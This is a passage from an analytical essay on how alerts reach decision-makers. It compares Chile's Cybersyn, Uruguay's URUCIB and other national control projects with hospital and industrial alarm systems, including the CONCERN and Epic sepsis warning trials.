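In management cybernetics terms, the telex was a feedback amplifier. It carried news of a blocked road to people who could reroute a truck, and who still made every decision. The command centres mattered as much as the machines, because Flores had staffed them with people who could act on the messages by giving orders in their own institutions.

The strike made the team's reputation. Flores became minister of economics, and CORFO set up an informatics directorate to connect more industries. Staff began compiling a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks from figures a few days old, and delivered it by hand to the presidential palace until September 1973. The government's economic statistics had previously taken six months to collect. The improvement in national feedback came mostly from asking people for figures more often and writing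 them up in a form a minister could read.

### What the coup and the delays explain

The simplest explanation for Cybersyn's failure is that the army stopped the project before it was finished. Medina writes that when the military ended Chile's political experiment with socialism, it also ended the experiment with cybernetic management. One soldier attacked the slides from the operations room with a knife. The new government then privatised most of the nationalised firms, which left the system with little to manage. The coup also cut short the team's plans to train workers to use the system.

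Cyberstride had been running for almost eighteen months by the time of the coup, and its faults were plain long before then. In April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that he had not seen a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and that few people on the team itself understood it. Managers accepted the work, he wrote, as far as it gave them tools for managing in the traditional way, and it might end in more bureaucracy if the team was not careful. The coup explains why nobody repaired Cybersyn, but it did not cause these problems.

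Delay explains much more of why Cybersyn did not work as designed, and it is why Shalizi calls Cyberstride "a complete flop". Late information can also lead a manager to correct for a shortage that is already over, as in the example of the plant that overshot its target.

Chilean engineers knew how to connect distant offices to a computer before Cybersyn began. Álvarez and Gutiérrez point out in *El proyecto Cybersyn* that the state bank had opened a teleprocessing network in 1969, built around an IBM computer and meant to cover the whole country. But the Cybersyn team had no computer of its own and no realistic chance of importing one, so it relied on punched cards and waited its turn on a shared machine. Fifteen years later, Ganón's team in Uruguay removed most of the delay with a dedicated personal computer.

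### Few plants and reluctant managers

Sources disagree about how many plants Cybersyn connected. In May 1973 Allende told Congress that 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, which earned half of the sector's revenue, were part of the system to some degree. Medina takes this to mean more than 100. Gómez-Venegas describes about 100 factories as the project's target. According to other accounts, engineers had modelled and connected only about twenty by the end.

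The words "in some measure" may explain the gap. A factory with a teleprinter in the office could count as part of the system even if no engineer had drawn its flowchart and agreed its indicators. Flowcharts took time because an engineer had to study each plant. Allende was also defending his record to a hostile Congress, which gave him a reason to prefer the larger number.

Low coverage would explain why CORFO never had a full picture of industry, but not why the system served the connected plants badly. Cyberstride tested each index against its own history, so a warning about polyester at one factory would have been no better or earlier if a thousand other factories had joined.

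The managers' behaviour explains more. The team had to keep reminding them to send their daily figures, which Benadof remembers as a great frustration. To win their initial cooperation, team members sometimes promised them a free teleprinter. Some owners of private factories also asked to join so they could get one.

The reluctance was sensible from a manager's point of view. He had to provide figures every day during shortages and political disputes, and in return he might eventually learn that his polyester was low. His superiors at CORFO would learn this no later than he did. Shalizi observes that the long delay gave busy managers little reason to send measurements early and often. Late figures delayed the warnings further, which gave managers even less reason to send figures promptly. This positive feedback loop would have continued under any government.

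A faster computer might have broken the vicious circle, but only if managers also had something to gain from an early alert. Beer's rule would have given them time to solve a problem before anyone asked about it. The staff instead alerted everyone at once, which removed managers' best reason to report honestly and on time. Delay and the routing of alerts together are therefore a better explanation than either alone, although nobody interviewed enough managers to establish what they thought.

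### The workers' absence and the limits of the indicators

Beer and Allende wanted workers to take part in running the system, and the team had instructions to build the factory models with workers' committees. Kohn told Medina that engineers often talked down to the workers, or ignored them and dealt with the managers. Some also played down the project's politics to avoid labour disputes. Most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed. Gómez-Venegas reaches a similar conclusion from the archives and his own interviews, which describe trained engineers working from technical reports. Espejo, however, says that engineers agreed the indicators with managers and workers. Kohn's account is hard to dismiss, because he modelled factories himself and the account does him no credit.

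Workers' limited part in building the models was a failure by Allende's own standard. It may also have made the warnings worse, but that is less certain. Workers might have suggested better indicators or told the engineers when a figure was regularly wrong, though their help would not have shortened the queue for the computer. At Mademsa, an electrical equipment maker, involvement gave workers a use for the figures, which they cited when asking for bonuses. But no one compared factories where workers had helped to build the model with factories where they had not.

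Another explanation is that the system measured only some of the variables the engineers needed to model the economy. Cyberstride tracked materials and finished goods, and used absenteeism as an indicator of social unrest. Medina argues that by 1973 inflation, the black market, political conflict and American foreign policy mattered more to the economy than anything on the flowcharts. The economy also kept changing while the engineers were trying to model it.

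Better indicators would not have been enough. If there is no foreign currency to pay for polyester, a manager gains little by learning of the shortage on the first day rather than the tenth. Ashby's law implies that information cannot make up for missing responses. The team put most of its effort into telling CORFO and the factories what was happening, and very little into giving them more ways to respond.

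Cybersyn is therefore weak evidence that computers will take over human judgement. Managers went on deciding as they had before, because the system's information seldom reached them in time to change their minds. The Observer, a London newspaper, was wrong to announce in January 1973 that a secret computer system was controlling the Chilean economy, as was a Chilean magazine that ran a similar story. But Cybersyn's record cannot show what managers would have done with alerts that were fast and usually right.

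### Espejo's reply to the critics

Espejo concedes that the operations room displayed a great deal of information but gave its occupants few ways to send their decisions to anyone outside. But he thinks critics who concentrate on the equipment overlook Cybersyn's "huge contribution", the Viable System Model, which the work in Chile helped to consolidate.

Espejo's later career gives him some support. After the coup he moved to Britain, where he and his students developed a new version of Cyberstride for microcomputers. His firm, Syncho, worked on it with clients such as Hoechst in Germany and Hydro Aluminium in Norway. He found that these companies were less interested in the software than in help with understanding their own organisation. Their computer departments could write programs, but the companies had nobody who could apply Beer's model.

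Stafford Beer had already written the book setting out his viable system model when he arrived in Santiago. Chile gave him a place to apply it, but little of it was put into practice. The plan to reorganise plants, enterprises and sectors around the model's five systems was never carried out, and staff apparently dropped the rule that gave a factory time to act on a problem before it was reported to higher levels. Cybersyn's failure is therefore poor evidence against the model, and the project cannot count as a success for it either.

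Espejo also made a more fundamental criticism than the complaints about slides and punched cards. Álvarez and Gutiérrez report his view that the project built a technology for conversation but neglected to design the conversations. Factories could in principle have telexed each other to swap polyester for spare parts, but they communicated very poorly, partly for technical reasons and more because of habit and design. The team brought people into the process without giving them a method for using their place in it.

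## What other national control projects achieved

In Uruguay, Beer had a second chance to carry out the Chilean plan. The system, URUCIB (from *Uruguay Cibernético*), went into service in the president's office in October 1988. It had a dedicated computer and much less delay than the Chilean system, so it is a better test of what happens when a warning can reach someone in time. Plans for similar systems in Mexico, Venezuela and the Soviet Union failed for reasons that had little to do with computers.

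### Milk, bus tickets and cement

Julio María Sanguinetti became president on 1 March 1985, after twelve years of military rule. The presidency owned no computers, and he asked Víctor Ganón, an engineer, to "think of something". Ganón had read one of Beer's lectures about Chile ten years earlier, while studying in London. He wrote to Beer in July, and Beer replied that he had been waiting twelve years for such a letter. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) helped pay for the project, and Beer visited four times in 1986 and 1987.

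On 3 July 1986 Ganón and Beer asked Sanguinetti what he wanted the system to show him. He sent for a folder that the central bank compiled for him every month and turned past the monetary tables to a page near the end. It listed his favourite indicators, about a dozen in all, including milk delivered to the main dairy cooperative, cattle slaughtered, bus tickets sold in Montevideo, cement consumption, building permits, electricity output and fish catches. He said he had advisers to study the financial figures, but as a politician he wanted to know how people were feeling.

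Beer was delighted, because he had feared that planning officials would care only about economic aggregates. The president's figures were close to daily life, but someone still had to find out why they changed. Bus ticket sales, for example, might fall because people had lost their jobs or because they had bought motorcycles.

### How an alert reached the president

Thirteen organisations supplied URUCIB with data. Their computers sent the figures to a personal computer in the presidency over the telex network, which the team had converted to carry data. There a program called Ciberfiltro tested the figures with the same forecasting method as Chile's Cyberstride. It automatically sent any alert to the management centre, a room close to the president's office, where he called up charts with a remote control. According to Ganón, the president could learn what had happened the day before.

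Ganón says in *No hay gato*, his 2019 book about the project, that the system opened with more than 700 original data series and over 1,000 derived from them. Many of the derived series were adjusted to remove seasonal changes. Suppose the dairy cooperative normally receives 3 million litres of milk a day in October and 2 million in June, and the seasonal factors for those months are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing each month's figure by its factor gives 2.5 million both times, so the program detects no change. If only 1.8 million litres arrive in June, the adjusted figure is 2.25 million, a 10 per cent fall that the season doesn't explain. Without the adjustment, the program might raise an alarm every winter.

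In April 1987 a member of the team showed the milk chart to P. J. Harrison, one of the inventors of the forecasting method. Harrison suggested three ways the program could handle a change. A person could flag the change in advance, the program could stop and wait for a person to intervene, or it could adjust itself after two observations.

Beer wanted the program to tune itself. He told the team that alerts must reach the centre "without delay or intermediate censorship", and complained that nobody had yet programmed this. He was right to worry, because an official who can hold back a warning can also soften it, as Australian officials later did when they briefed their minister about Robodebt. The finished system delivered its alerts automatically, but the team also wrote a calibration manual, which suggests that people kept adjusting the filter and so influenced what counted as an alert.

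Beer's demand also conflicted with the head start he had wanted for Chile's factories. According to Ganón, an alert about electricity bypassed the electricity company and went to the president's room. The program could have held the president's copy for a week and then sent it automatically, which would have given the company its head start and still prevented censorship.

### The delays that remained

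Only figures produced daily could show the president what had happened the day before. Uruguay's official index of industrial output came out quarterly, about 60 days after the quarter ended, so the January figure appeared at the end of May.

Ganón's team worked around this by taking 65 monthly series that various organisations already collected and selecting the ten that together best predicted the official index. They included milk deliveries, flour and sugar production, crude oil processed, cars assembled, and the energy used to make paper and cement. The resulting estimate was ready soon after each month ended, two to four months before the official figure. It was a useful feedback amplifier because it provided information earlier without requiring anyone to fill in another form. Ganón reports that the monthly estimates were useful mainly for showing whether output was above or below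 its level a year earlier, and that the quarterly ones were more accurate.

The remaining delays came from people and their institutions. One organisation's only contact went on leave and nobody took over. Another's board postponed a demonstration because several directors were ill, and six months later it still had not set a new date. The staff who supplied the data had their own jobs, and Ganón recognised that their employers probably judged them on those.

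Presidential attention helped. After Sanguinetti showed URUCIB to the general manager of the state electricity company, the company cleared up many of its outstanding problems with the data. Ariel Davrieux, the director of planning and budget, had a copy of the system in his office, so he could see which central bank figures were late, and he complained to the bank.

Ganón found that the heads of public bodies usually supported URUCIB, as did the staff who produced the data. Most of the resistance came from senior and middle managers, who he thinks feared losing power. The central bank took seven months to turn down its own copy of the system. Managers there told him that the $15,000 contribution was too high and that the levels above them would not find the system useful.

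Their reluctance resembles that of the Chilean factory managers, and it persisted even after the technical delay was gone. The managers may have disliked the extra work as much as the loss of power, and a faster computer gave them no reason to accept either.

### Beer's dispute with the local team

Beer wanted URUCIB to take its indicators only from production flowcharts, as Cybersyn had. In his last report, in November 1987, he complained that the series collected so far were mostly "orthodox measures of orthodox quantities". He thought cybernetic modelling was mainly useful for detecting instability as it began, and that this required indices based on the flowcharts.

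Ganón and his colleagues drew flowcharts, including for the state fuel, telephone and electricity companies, but they also wanted financial data from the economy ministry and the central bank, and the figures Sanguinetti had asked for. They worked from the president's office and could request information from any part of government. Cybersyn, based in the industrial development agency, had lacked financial data and any figures on copper or agriculture. Beer and the team never agreed, and the team used its own approach. Ganón argues that Beer's rule would have left out the markets and customers that the enterprises served.

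If an oil refinery is running at 70 per cent of capacity, a flowchart index can show which stage is holding it back, and the refinery's manager can probably do something about it. The index cannot show that motorists are buying less petrol because they have lost their jobs. Bus ticket sales might show that, but whoever counts the tickets cannot create jobs. Beer's indices show a particular manager where to act, while Sanguinetti's cover more of what a government needs to know. A president needs both, so the team was right to reject Beer's restriction, though Beer had identified a real weakness in general statistics.

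Beer did not keep strictly to his own principle. In the same report, he urged the team to include "democratic and social indices" when the management centre opened, so that people would not see the project as undemocratic or technocratic. Such indices seem very difficult to derive from a flowchart of a refinery.

### Delivery, inheritance and export

By the end of 1987 Beer had asked the team to describe him as a consultant instead of co-director, because the old title suggested that he had some control over the project. He also predicted that the project would take many years at its current pace. The team finished URUCIB in August 1988 and delivered it to Sanguinetti on 3 October. Sanguinetti used it until his term ended in March 1990.

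His successor, Luis Alberto Lacalle, came from a rival party, but after seeing a demonstration in April 1990 he said he was happy to inherit the system. Ganón gives two accounts of what came next. In an article comparing URUCIB with Cybersyn, he writes that Lacalle used URUCIB throughout his term, which ended in 1995. In his book, he says that the team had almost no access to the new president and that Lacalle withdrew his support. The UNDP no longer wanted to pay, and maintaining the system and adding a few functions would have cost about $100,000 a year. In early 1992 the planning office replaced the project's director, Ganón's sister Elena, with a career civil servant. She resigned, as did all the consultants the UNDP had hired.

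Both accounts could be partly true, since software can keep running after its developers leave. But by then URUCIB handled 2,672 series and relied on the thirteen organisations to keep sending data. Without a strong team and an interested president, it probably became less useful, even if the screen in the management centre still worked.

The province of Buenos Aires signed an agreement for the system in February 1990, and Argentina's national presidency signed one in November 1991. Elena Ganón and a colleague installed the system in the Nicaraguan presidency in the summer of 1991, and it was still in use there in 2005. At home, the social security bank used a copy until at least 1995.

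The exports, which Ganón calls the test of the market, were an easy test. Argentina's presidency paid nothing. Nicaragua's copy cost $30,000, which came through the UNDP, and the social security bank paid $15,000. Ganón mentions no other paying customers. The exports show that the idea appealed to several governments and that the software was portable. Nicaragua's fourteen years of use are stronger evidence that the system was useful, because few offices would keep supplying it with data for that long if nobody looked at it.

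### Espejo's criticism and Ganón's answer

In December 2019 Espejo wrote to Ganón after reading his book. He was impressed by Sanguinetti's support and by signs that URUCIB had influenced national decisions, but he found almost nothing about the Viable System Model's effect on how Uruguay governed itself. He wrote that the main achievements were the filter and the management centre. These made URUCIB an executive information system, software that gives senior managers a quick view of selected figures, but it had not become "an instrument to balance power between the government and companies". He thought such a system might make a society more efficient without making it more effective.

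In comments on one of Espejo's articles about Chile, Ganón argued that too much emphasis on balancing variety could turn Beer's model into an ideology. Espejo replied that managers always have some way of coping with complexity, often coercion, and that describing how they do it is not ideological. He conceded that people reveal their ideology when they choose one way over another.

Ganón's book gives a more practical answer. The team modelled most of the participating state companies and banks as viable systems but could not persuade them to use the models, and he admits that the results were meagre. The model was based on autonomous units, but the team often found hidden hierarchies. Changing how people worked and communicated was also very difficult. Beer had wanted Uruguay's nineteen municipalities to communicate directly with each other, but Ganón says the technology was not available.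 This explanation is weak, because telex could already carry messages between any two offices that had a machine.

The two men therefore largely agree about what happened but differ on whether the team should have attempted more. Beer bears some responsibility for the result. He told Ganón that the management centre was an extension of the president's fingers, and he insisted on having the president as his main client. A system designed this way was likely to strengthen the president more than anyone else.

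URUCIB did not displace President Sanguinetti's judgement. He had helped choose the indicators, could check the source, unit and calculation method for each series, and decided for himself what to do. The electricity company's engineers gained no new powers, but the president could now see sooner when their output fell. Faster feedback helped him, the person the team had built the system for, and left the relations of power much as they were. This supports the view that the distribution of authority determines what such a tool does.

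The art historian and media theorist José-Carlos Mariátegui gives a more generous account in *Beyond Project Cybersyn*, which traces Beer's work in Latin America over four decades. The paper's abstract names Uruguay and Colombia as places where the Viable System Model showed its potential for genuine organisational democracy. The Colombian projects, led by the cybernetician Angela Espinosa, applied the model to auditing and education reform. The claim about Uruguay is hard to reconcile with Ganón's own admission, which deserves more weight because he had every reason to claim a success.

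### Mexico, Venezuela and the Soviet Union

Beer spent 1983 in Mexico trying to improve food distribution. According to a summary of *Beyond Project Cybersyn*, the funds went to "aviators", a Mexican name for people who draw a public salary without doing the job. Beer explained what had gone wrong in a memo to President Miguel de la Madrid, and later told Ganón that the year had made him a great expert on corruption.

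A feedback loop can still work when officials steal some of the money. Suppose a district is short of 100 tonnes of maize. The government pays for 100 tonnes, but officials steal 40 per cent of the money and only 60 tonnes arrive. If the next report accurately records a shortage of 40 tonnes, the government pays for 40 more and 24 arrive, which leaves the district 16 tonnes short. The shortage keeps shrinking, although the government overpays for the maize. But if the thieves also write the reports, they will record that all 100 tonnes arrived. The government then sees no shortage, and the district remains 40 tonnes short. Nobody has shown that officials falsified the figures in Beer's project, but anyone stealing from it had a reason to do so.

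The Venezuelan project, Cybervenez, never got far enough to face this problem. Ganón joined Beer in Caracas in December 1988, the day before Carlos Andrés Pérez won the presidential election. Their hosts were a group led by Luis Raúl Matos Azócar, a former planning minister, who all assumed he would get an important ministry. Pérez did not appoint him. In February 1989, during an economic crisis, a rise in fares set off violent protests known as the Caracazo. Mariátegui says the project collapsed because of the crisis and the unrest. Ganón's account suggests that it had already lost its best route into government, so it might have failed even without them.

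The Soviet project, OGAS, was much larger. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed in the early 1960s to link computers across the country so that planners could manage the economy with current information. The plan had three levels, with a centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local terminals. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters blames its failure more on rivalry within the state than on poor technology. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration each feared that the other would gain from controlling the network. In October 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to approve the full plan and supported a smaller programme of separate computer centres. Ministries kept building their own systems, many of which could not exchange data.

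The ministries correctly saw that controlling the network would bring power. Each could block a plan that favoured a rival, and no one below the top leadership could overrule them. OGAS could not begin until the ministries agreed. Uruguay's central bank resisted in a similar way, but it was one of thirteen data suppliers, and URUCIB could open without its full cooperation.

### The projects compared

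A dash in the table means that the project had no national system in service to which the question could apply.

| Project | Sponsor | Delay | Who chose the indicators | Who received alerts | Local discretion | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, Cybersyn | State development agency, with Allende's support | A few days to more than two weeks | Engineers, mostly with factory managers | Agency and perhaps the factory at the same time | Managers decided much as before, but their promised head start apparently lapsed | Ended after the 1973 coup |
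| Uruguay, URUCIB | President's office, with UN funds | About a day for daily figures, months for some official statistics | President and project team | President's management centre | Agencies ran their own affairs and could delay their data, but had no evident head start | In service from 1988; team resigned in 1992; copies used abroad |
| Mexico, food distribution | Planning ministry | – | – | – | Officials were able to divert funds | Failed through corruption |
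| Venezuela, Cybervenez | Former minister hoping to return to office | – | – | – | – | Collapsed in 1989 |
| Soviet Union, OGAS | Glushkov's institute, seeking approval from the leadership | – | – | – | Ministries kept separate systems | Full plan blocked in 1970 |

Only Chile and Uruguay produced alerts, and their systems differed in technology, politics and purpose, so the table cannot show which arrangement of authority works best. The failures are more informative. They show that before its software matters, a project needs a sponsor who holds office, data suppliers who cannot all refuse, and people to carry out its corrections who do not profit from the errors.

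### Use is not the same as better decisions

Most information about URUCIB comes from Ganón, who directed it for five years and calls his own book self-referential. He admits that the Viable System Model produced meagre results and that managers resisted, which makes him more credible on those points than on the system's success. Espejo worked on Cybersyn and formed his view of URUCIB partly from Ganón's book, so his praise is not independent evidence. Accounts of the decisive Soviet meeting likewise rely heavily on Glushkov's recollections.

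Sanguinetti's use of the system does not show he governed better with it. He might have made the same decisions with the monthly folder, or reacted too quickly to a figure that would have returned to normal anyway. When the weekly *Búsqueda* described URUCIB in February 1990, the system had been running for well over a year, but the article illustrated how a president might use it with a hypothetical meeting about an energy crisis.

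The team could have tested the system's value at the time by recording each alert, when officials would otherwise have heard of the problem, and what the president did about it. It would also have needed to check how many of the downturns that later appeared in official statistics had raised no alert. The team did check its first six forecasts of industrial output against the published index, but there was no comparable published record against which to check a president's decisions.

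## Whether escalation signals reach someone who can act

In Chile and Uruguay, warnings were few and often slow. Software can now raise an alert about almost any deviation within seconds. People who receive escalation signals, which pass a problem to someone with more authority, are therefore more likely to get too many than too few. Hospitals provide the best evidence on what happens after an alert, because researchers there have tested early warnings in large trials and can measure the effect on deaths.

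### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Suppose an organisation handles 10,000 cases a month, and 50 of them are real problems. A detector catches 90 per cent of the real problems (45) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,950 cases (about 498). Staff receive about 543 alerts, of which about one in 12 is real.

Statisticians call the share of alerts that are real the positive predictive value, or PPV:

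$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases that are real problems, $s$ is the share of real problems the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The example gives 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.04975), so 8.3 per cent of flagged cases are real problems. This share is low, even though the detector is right about 95 per cent of harmless cases, because harmless cases outnumber real problems by 199 to one.

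A better detector greatly increases the share of alerts that are real. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of harmless cases, it would raise about 95 alerts, nearly half of them real. But if the problems were also ten times rarer, that share would fall back to 8 per cent.

Suppose the team has time to check 100 alerts a month. If it picks them at random from the original 543, it finds about eight real problems and never looks at the other 37 that the detector caught. The table compares some ways of doing better, using invented but plausible rates.

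| Arrangement | Alerts | Real problems among them | Real problems found in up to 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, alerts checked at random | 543 | 45 | 8 |
| Lower threshold (catches 98%, wrongly flags 15%) | 1,542 | 49 | 3 |
| Higher threshold (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.7%) | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Second check (passes 80% of real alerts, 10% of false ones) | 86 | 36 | 36 |
| Ranking by severity | 543 | 45 | 11, including all 10 grave ones |

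Lowering the threshold puts four more problems on the team's list, but the team finds fewer problems because false alerts use up its time. Raising it makes the list short enough to finish but leaves off 20 of the 50 problems.

The second check gives the best result here, but a person or software has to carry it out. A person spending two minutes on each of the 543 alerts would need about 18 hours. Software is quicker, but if it uses the same data as the detector, it will tend to make the same mistakes and remove fewer false alerts than assumed in the table.

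Suppose the team ranks alerts by how serious they look, and that 10 of the 45 real problems are serious but 80 false alerts look just as serious. The team checks those 90 first and then 10 of the rest. It finds all 10 serious problems but far fewer problems overall than with the higher threshold, which would keep about seven of the serious ones if they were no easier to detect than the others. Whether finding three more serious problems is worth missing 22 minor ones is a judgement about the organisation's goals.

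### Toyota's andon cord

Some escalation signals work well without any prediction. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who finds a crooked bolt or falls behind pulls a cord or, in some plants, presses a button. A board of lights called the andon shows which station needs help, and the team leader walks over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, then stops unless the two of them have fixed the problem and cancelled the signal.

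Workers pull the cord because someone who can fix the problem comes at once. Most pulls never stop the line, so asking for help causes little disruption. Managers also have to treat a pull as part of the job. John Shook, who helped to set up NUMMI, Toyota's joint venture with General Motors in California, recounts in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that GM staff asked whether Toyota really meant to give workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it meant to give them the obligation.

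NUMMI reopened a GM plant with a bad reputation and rehired many of its old workers. Shook reports that within about a year the plant's quality was among GM's best. This suggests that the workers could always spot defects, but Toyota also changed their training, teams and job security, so the andon cord alone does not explain the improvement.

The cord works only if there are enough team leaders to answer it. If a leader has six workers, and each pulls the cord ten times a shift for a one-minute problem, the leader spends an hour answering calls. With 60 workers, the calls would take ten hours, which is longer than the shift, and workers would soon learn that nobody comes. As in Beer's design for the algedonic signal, the people nearest the problem get the first chance to solve it.

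### Alarm floods in refineries and hospitals

In control rooms, alarms can arrive faster than operators can respond to them. In July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system displayed 87 per cent of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, so the priority ranking was little help. EEMUA, an industry association, recommends no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and no more than ten in the ten minutes after a serious upset.

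Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded over 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive care beds in one American hospital. Most were silent messages on a screen, but each bed still averaged 187 audible alarms a day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers reviewed, 89 per cent were false. Because most of the alarms they hear require no action, staff respond late or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

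More monitoring may therefore do less good than expected. In *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026) put wrist monitors on patients recovering from surgery on two wards. The wards alternated, about four weeks at a time, between sending alerts to nurses' phones and silencing all but the most extreme ones. If the patient's own nurse did not respond, the alert went to other nurses and then to the unit manager.

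Among the 798 patients analysed, those with active alerts typically spent 71 minutes of their first 48 hours with low blood oxygen, compared with 104 minutes for the others. Time with low blood pressure or a fast heartbeat did not fall significantly. Staff started oxygen treatment about equally often in both groups (55 and 54 per cent), and transfers to intensive care and deaths did not differ significantly. Khanna and colleagues suggest alarm fatigue as a reason staff did not do more. That is plausible, but the records of nurses' bedside actions were too poor to test it. With only 11 deaths, the trial was also too small to show an effect on survival.

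### How CONCERN turns nurses' checks into a warning

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before measurements show it. The patient may look paler or take longer to recover after turning over in bed. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and writes more down, but doctors seldom see this pattern in the records. CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), is a machine-learning system that detects the pattern and shows it to the whole team.

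The supplement to the published trial, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), gives examples of actions by nurses that count as signals. A nurse may measure vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires it only every six, or check a patient at an unusual hour, such as by waking them at night to take blood pressure. A nurse may also hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is near 60 when it is usually about 90. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) reports that the model relies mainly on the times and types of entries, and only slightly on the words in nurses' notes.

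Every hour, the software analyses the previous 24 hours of records and assigns each patient a green, yellow or red icon for low, increased or high risk. The icon appears in the patient list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in, and it doesn't interrupt their work. Double-clicking it shows the reasons for the score and its recent trend, and staff can then open the entries behind each reason. Nurses have no extra forms to fill in.

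CONCERN's developers say that it predicts deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other systems. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021), the source of this figure, compared CONCERN with two standard scores based on vital signs. A red CONCERN score was roughly as informative about an event 48 hours away as a high standard score was about an event six hours away. Because this compares how well the scores separate groups of patients, it does not mean that staff learn about each patient 42 hours sooner.

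### What the CONCERN trial found

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) describe a trial at four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show the CONCERN warning score and 37 to continue with usual care. Each health system took part for a year, one from October 2020 and the other from October 2021. The hospitals' rules for escalating care stayed the same in both groups.

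The analysis covered 60,893 hospital encounters, 33,024 with the score and 27,869 without. It included adults who stayed more than 24 hours and excluded those in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

| Outcome | With CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower risk |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 8.6% shorter |
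| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 24.9% higher risk |
| Cardiac arrests | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | Not significant |
| Readmissions within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | Not significant |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in the risk of death was 22 to 47 per cent. NEJM Journal Watch puts the benefit at one fewer death for every 250 patients. Rossetti and colleagues describe the stay as 11.2 per cent shorter, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6 per cent. The confidence interval for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, only just excluded zero effect.

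The rise in transfers may be part of how the system works. If doctors learn sooner that a nurse is worried, they may move the patient to intensive care while treatment can still help, though some of those patients might have recovered on the ward. A warning cannot help much if no intensive care bed is free. Peter Liu, a physician, writes in *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation* that a hospital would be prudent to increase its intensive care capacity before introducing such a system.

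The headline death count can miss deaths because the analysis recorded only the first event for each patient. In both groups, the deaths, live discharges, cardiac arrests, sepsis cases and unplanned transfers add up to the number of encounters. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there two days later would count as a transfer, not a death. Since CONCERN increased transfers, it may have moved some deaths out of the count.

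This probably does not explain the whole difference. At the usual-care death rate, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths, 133 more than the trial counted, but it had only about 58 more transfers than the usual-care transfer rate predicts. Counting every death in each group would still be more convincing than counting only deaths with no earlier event.

The usual-care group also had 12 intensive care units while the CONCERN group had nine, and usual-care patients had slightly more chronic illness. The analysis adjusted for both differences. Patients moved between units, staff knew which units had the score, and those units also received training, pocket cards and posters. Both health systems are in cities, and the trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rossetti and colleagues explain the results by saying that the score gave the whole team a shared awareness of risk, but this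 is an inference because they do not report what staff did after an icon turned red.

### A signal that depends on nurses

CONCERN is a good example of software that amplifies feedback. Nurses supply the judgement, the software makes it visible, and clinicians decide what to do. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

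The score's dependence on nurses is also a weakness. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not one of the trial's authors, points out in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that nurses record things differently even within one unit. On a busy shift they may enter their measurements late, and shifts are often busiest when patients are sickest. If a hospital cut its nursing staff, the remaining nurses would have less time for extra checks, and a patient's score might stay green because nobody had checked on the patient. Doctors who trusted the green icon would then be worse off than doctors who had no score.

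Nurses might also change their habits once they know that extra checks raise the score. For this reason, the original plan allowed a new version of the model every three months, but an interim analysis found no need for one, so the trial kept the same version throughout. A nurse who checks a patient more often to get a doctor's attention is using CONCERN rather like an andon cord. This could be useful, as long as nurses don't start doing it for every patient.

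### Warnings calculated from physiology

Most hospital warning systems calculate risk mainly from vital signs and laboratory results. The best-known failure is the first sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts for 6,971 of them but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Many of those were of no use to staff, because the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 alerts.

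Epic released a second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged encounters involved sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. When the new model was right, it typically flagged the case 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

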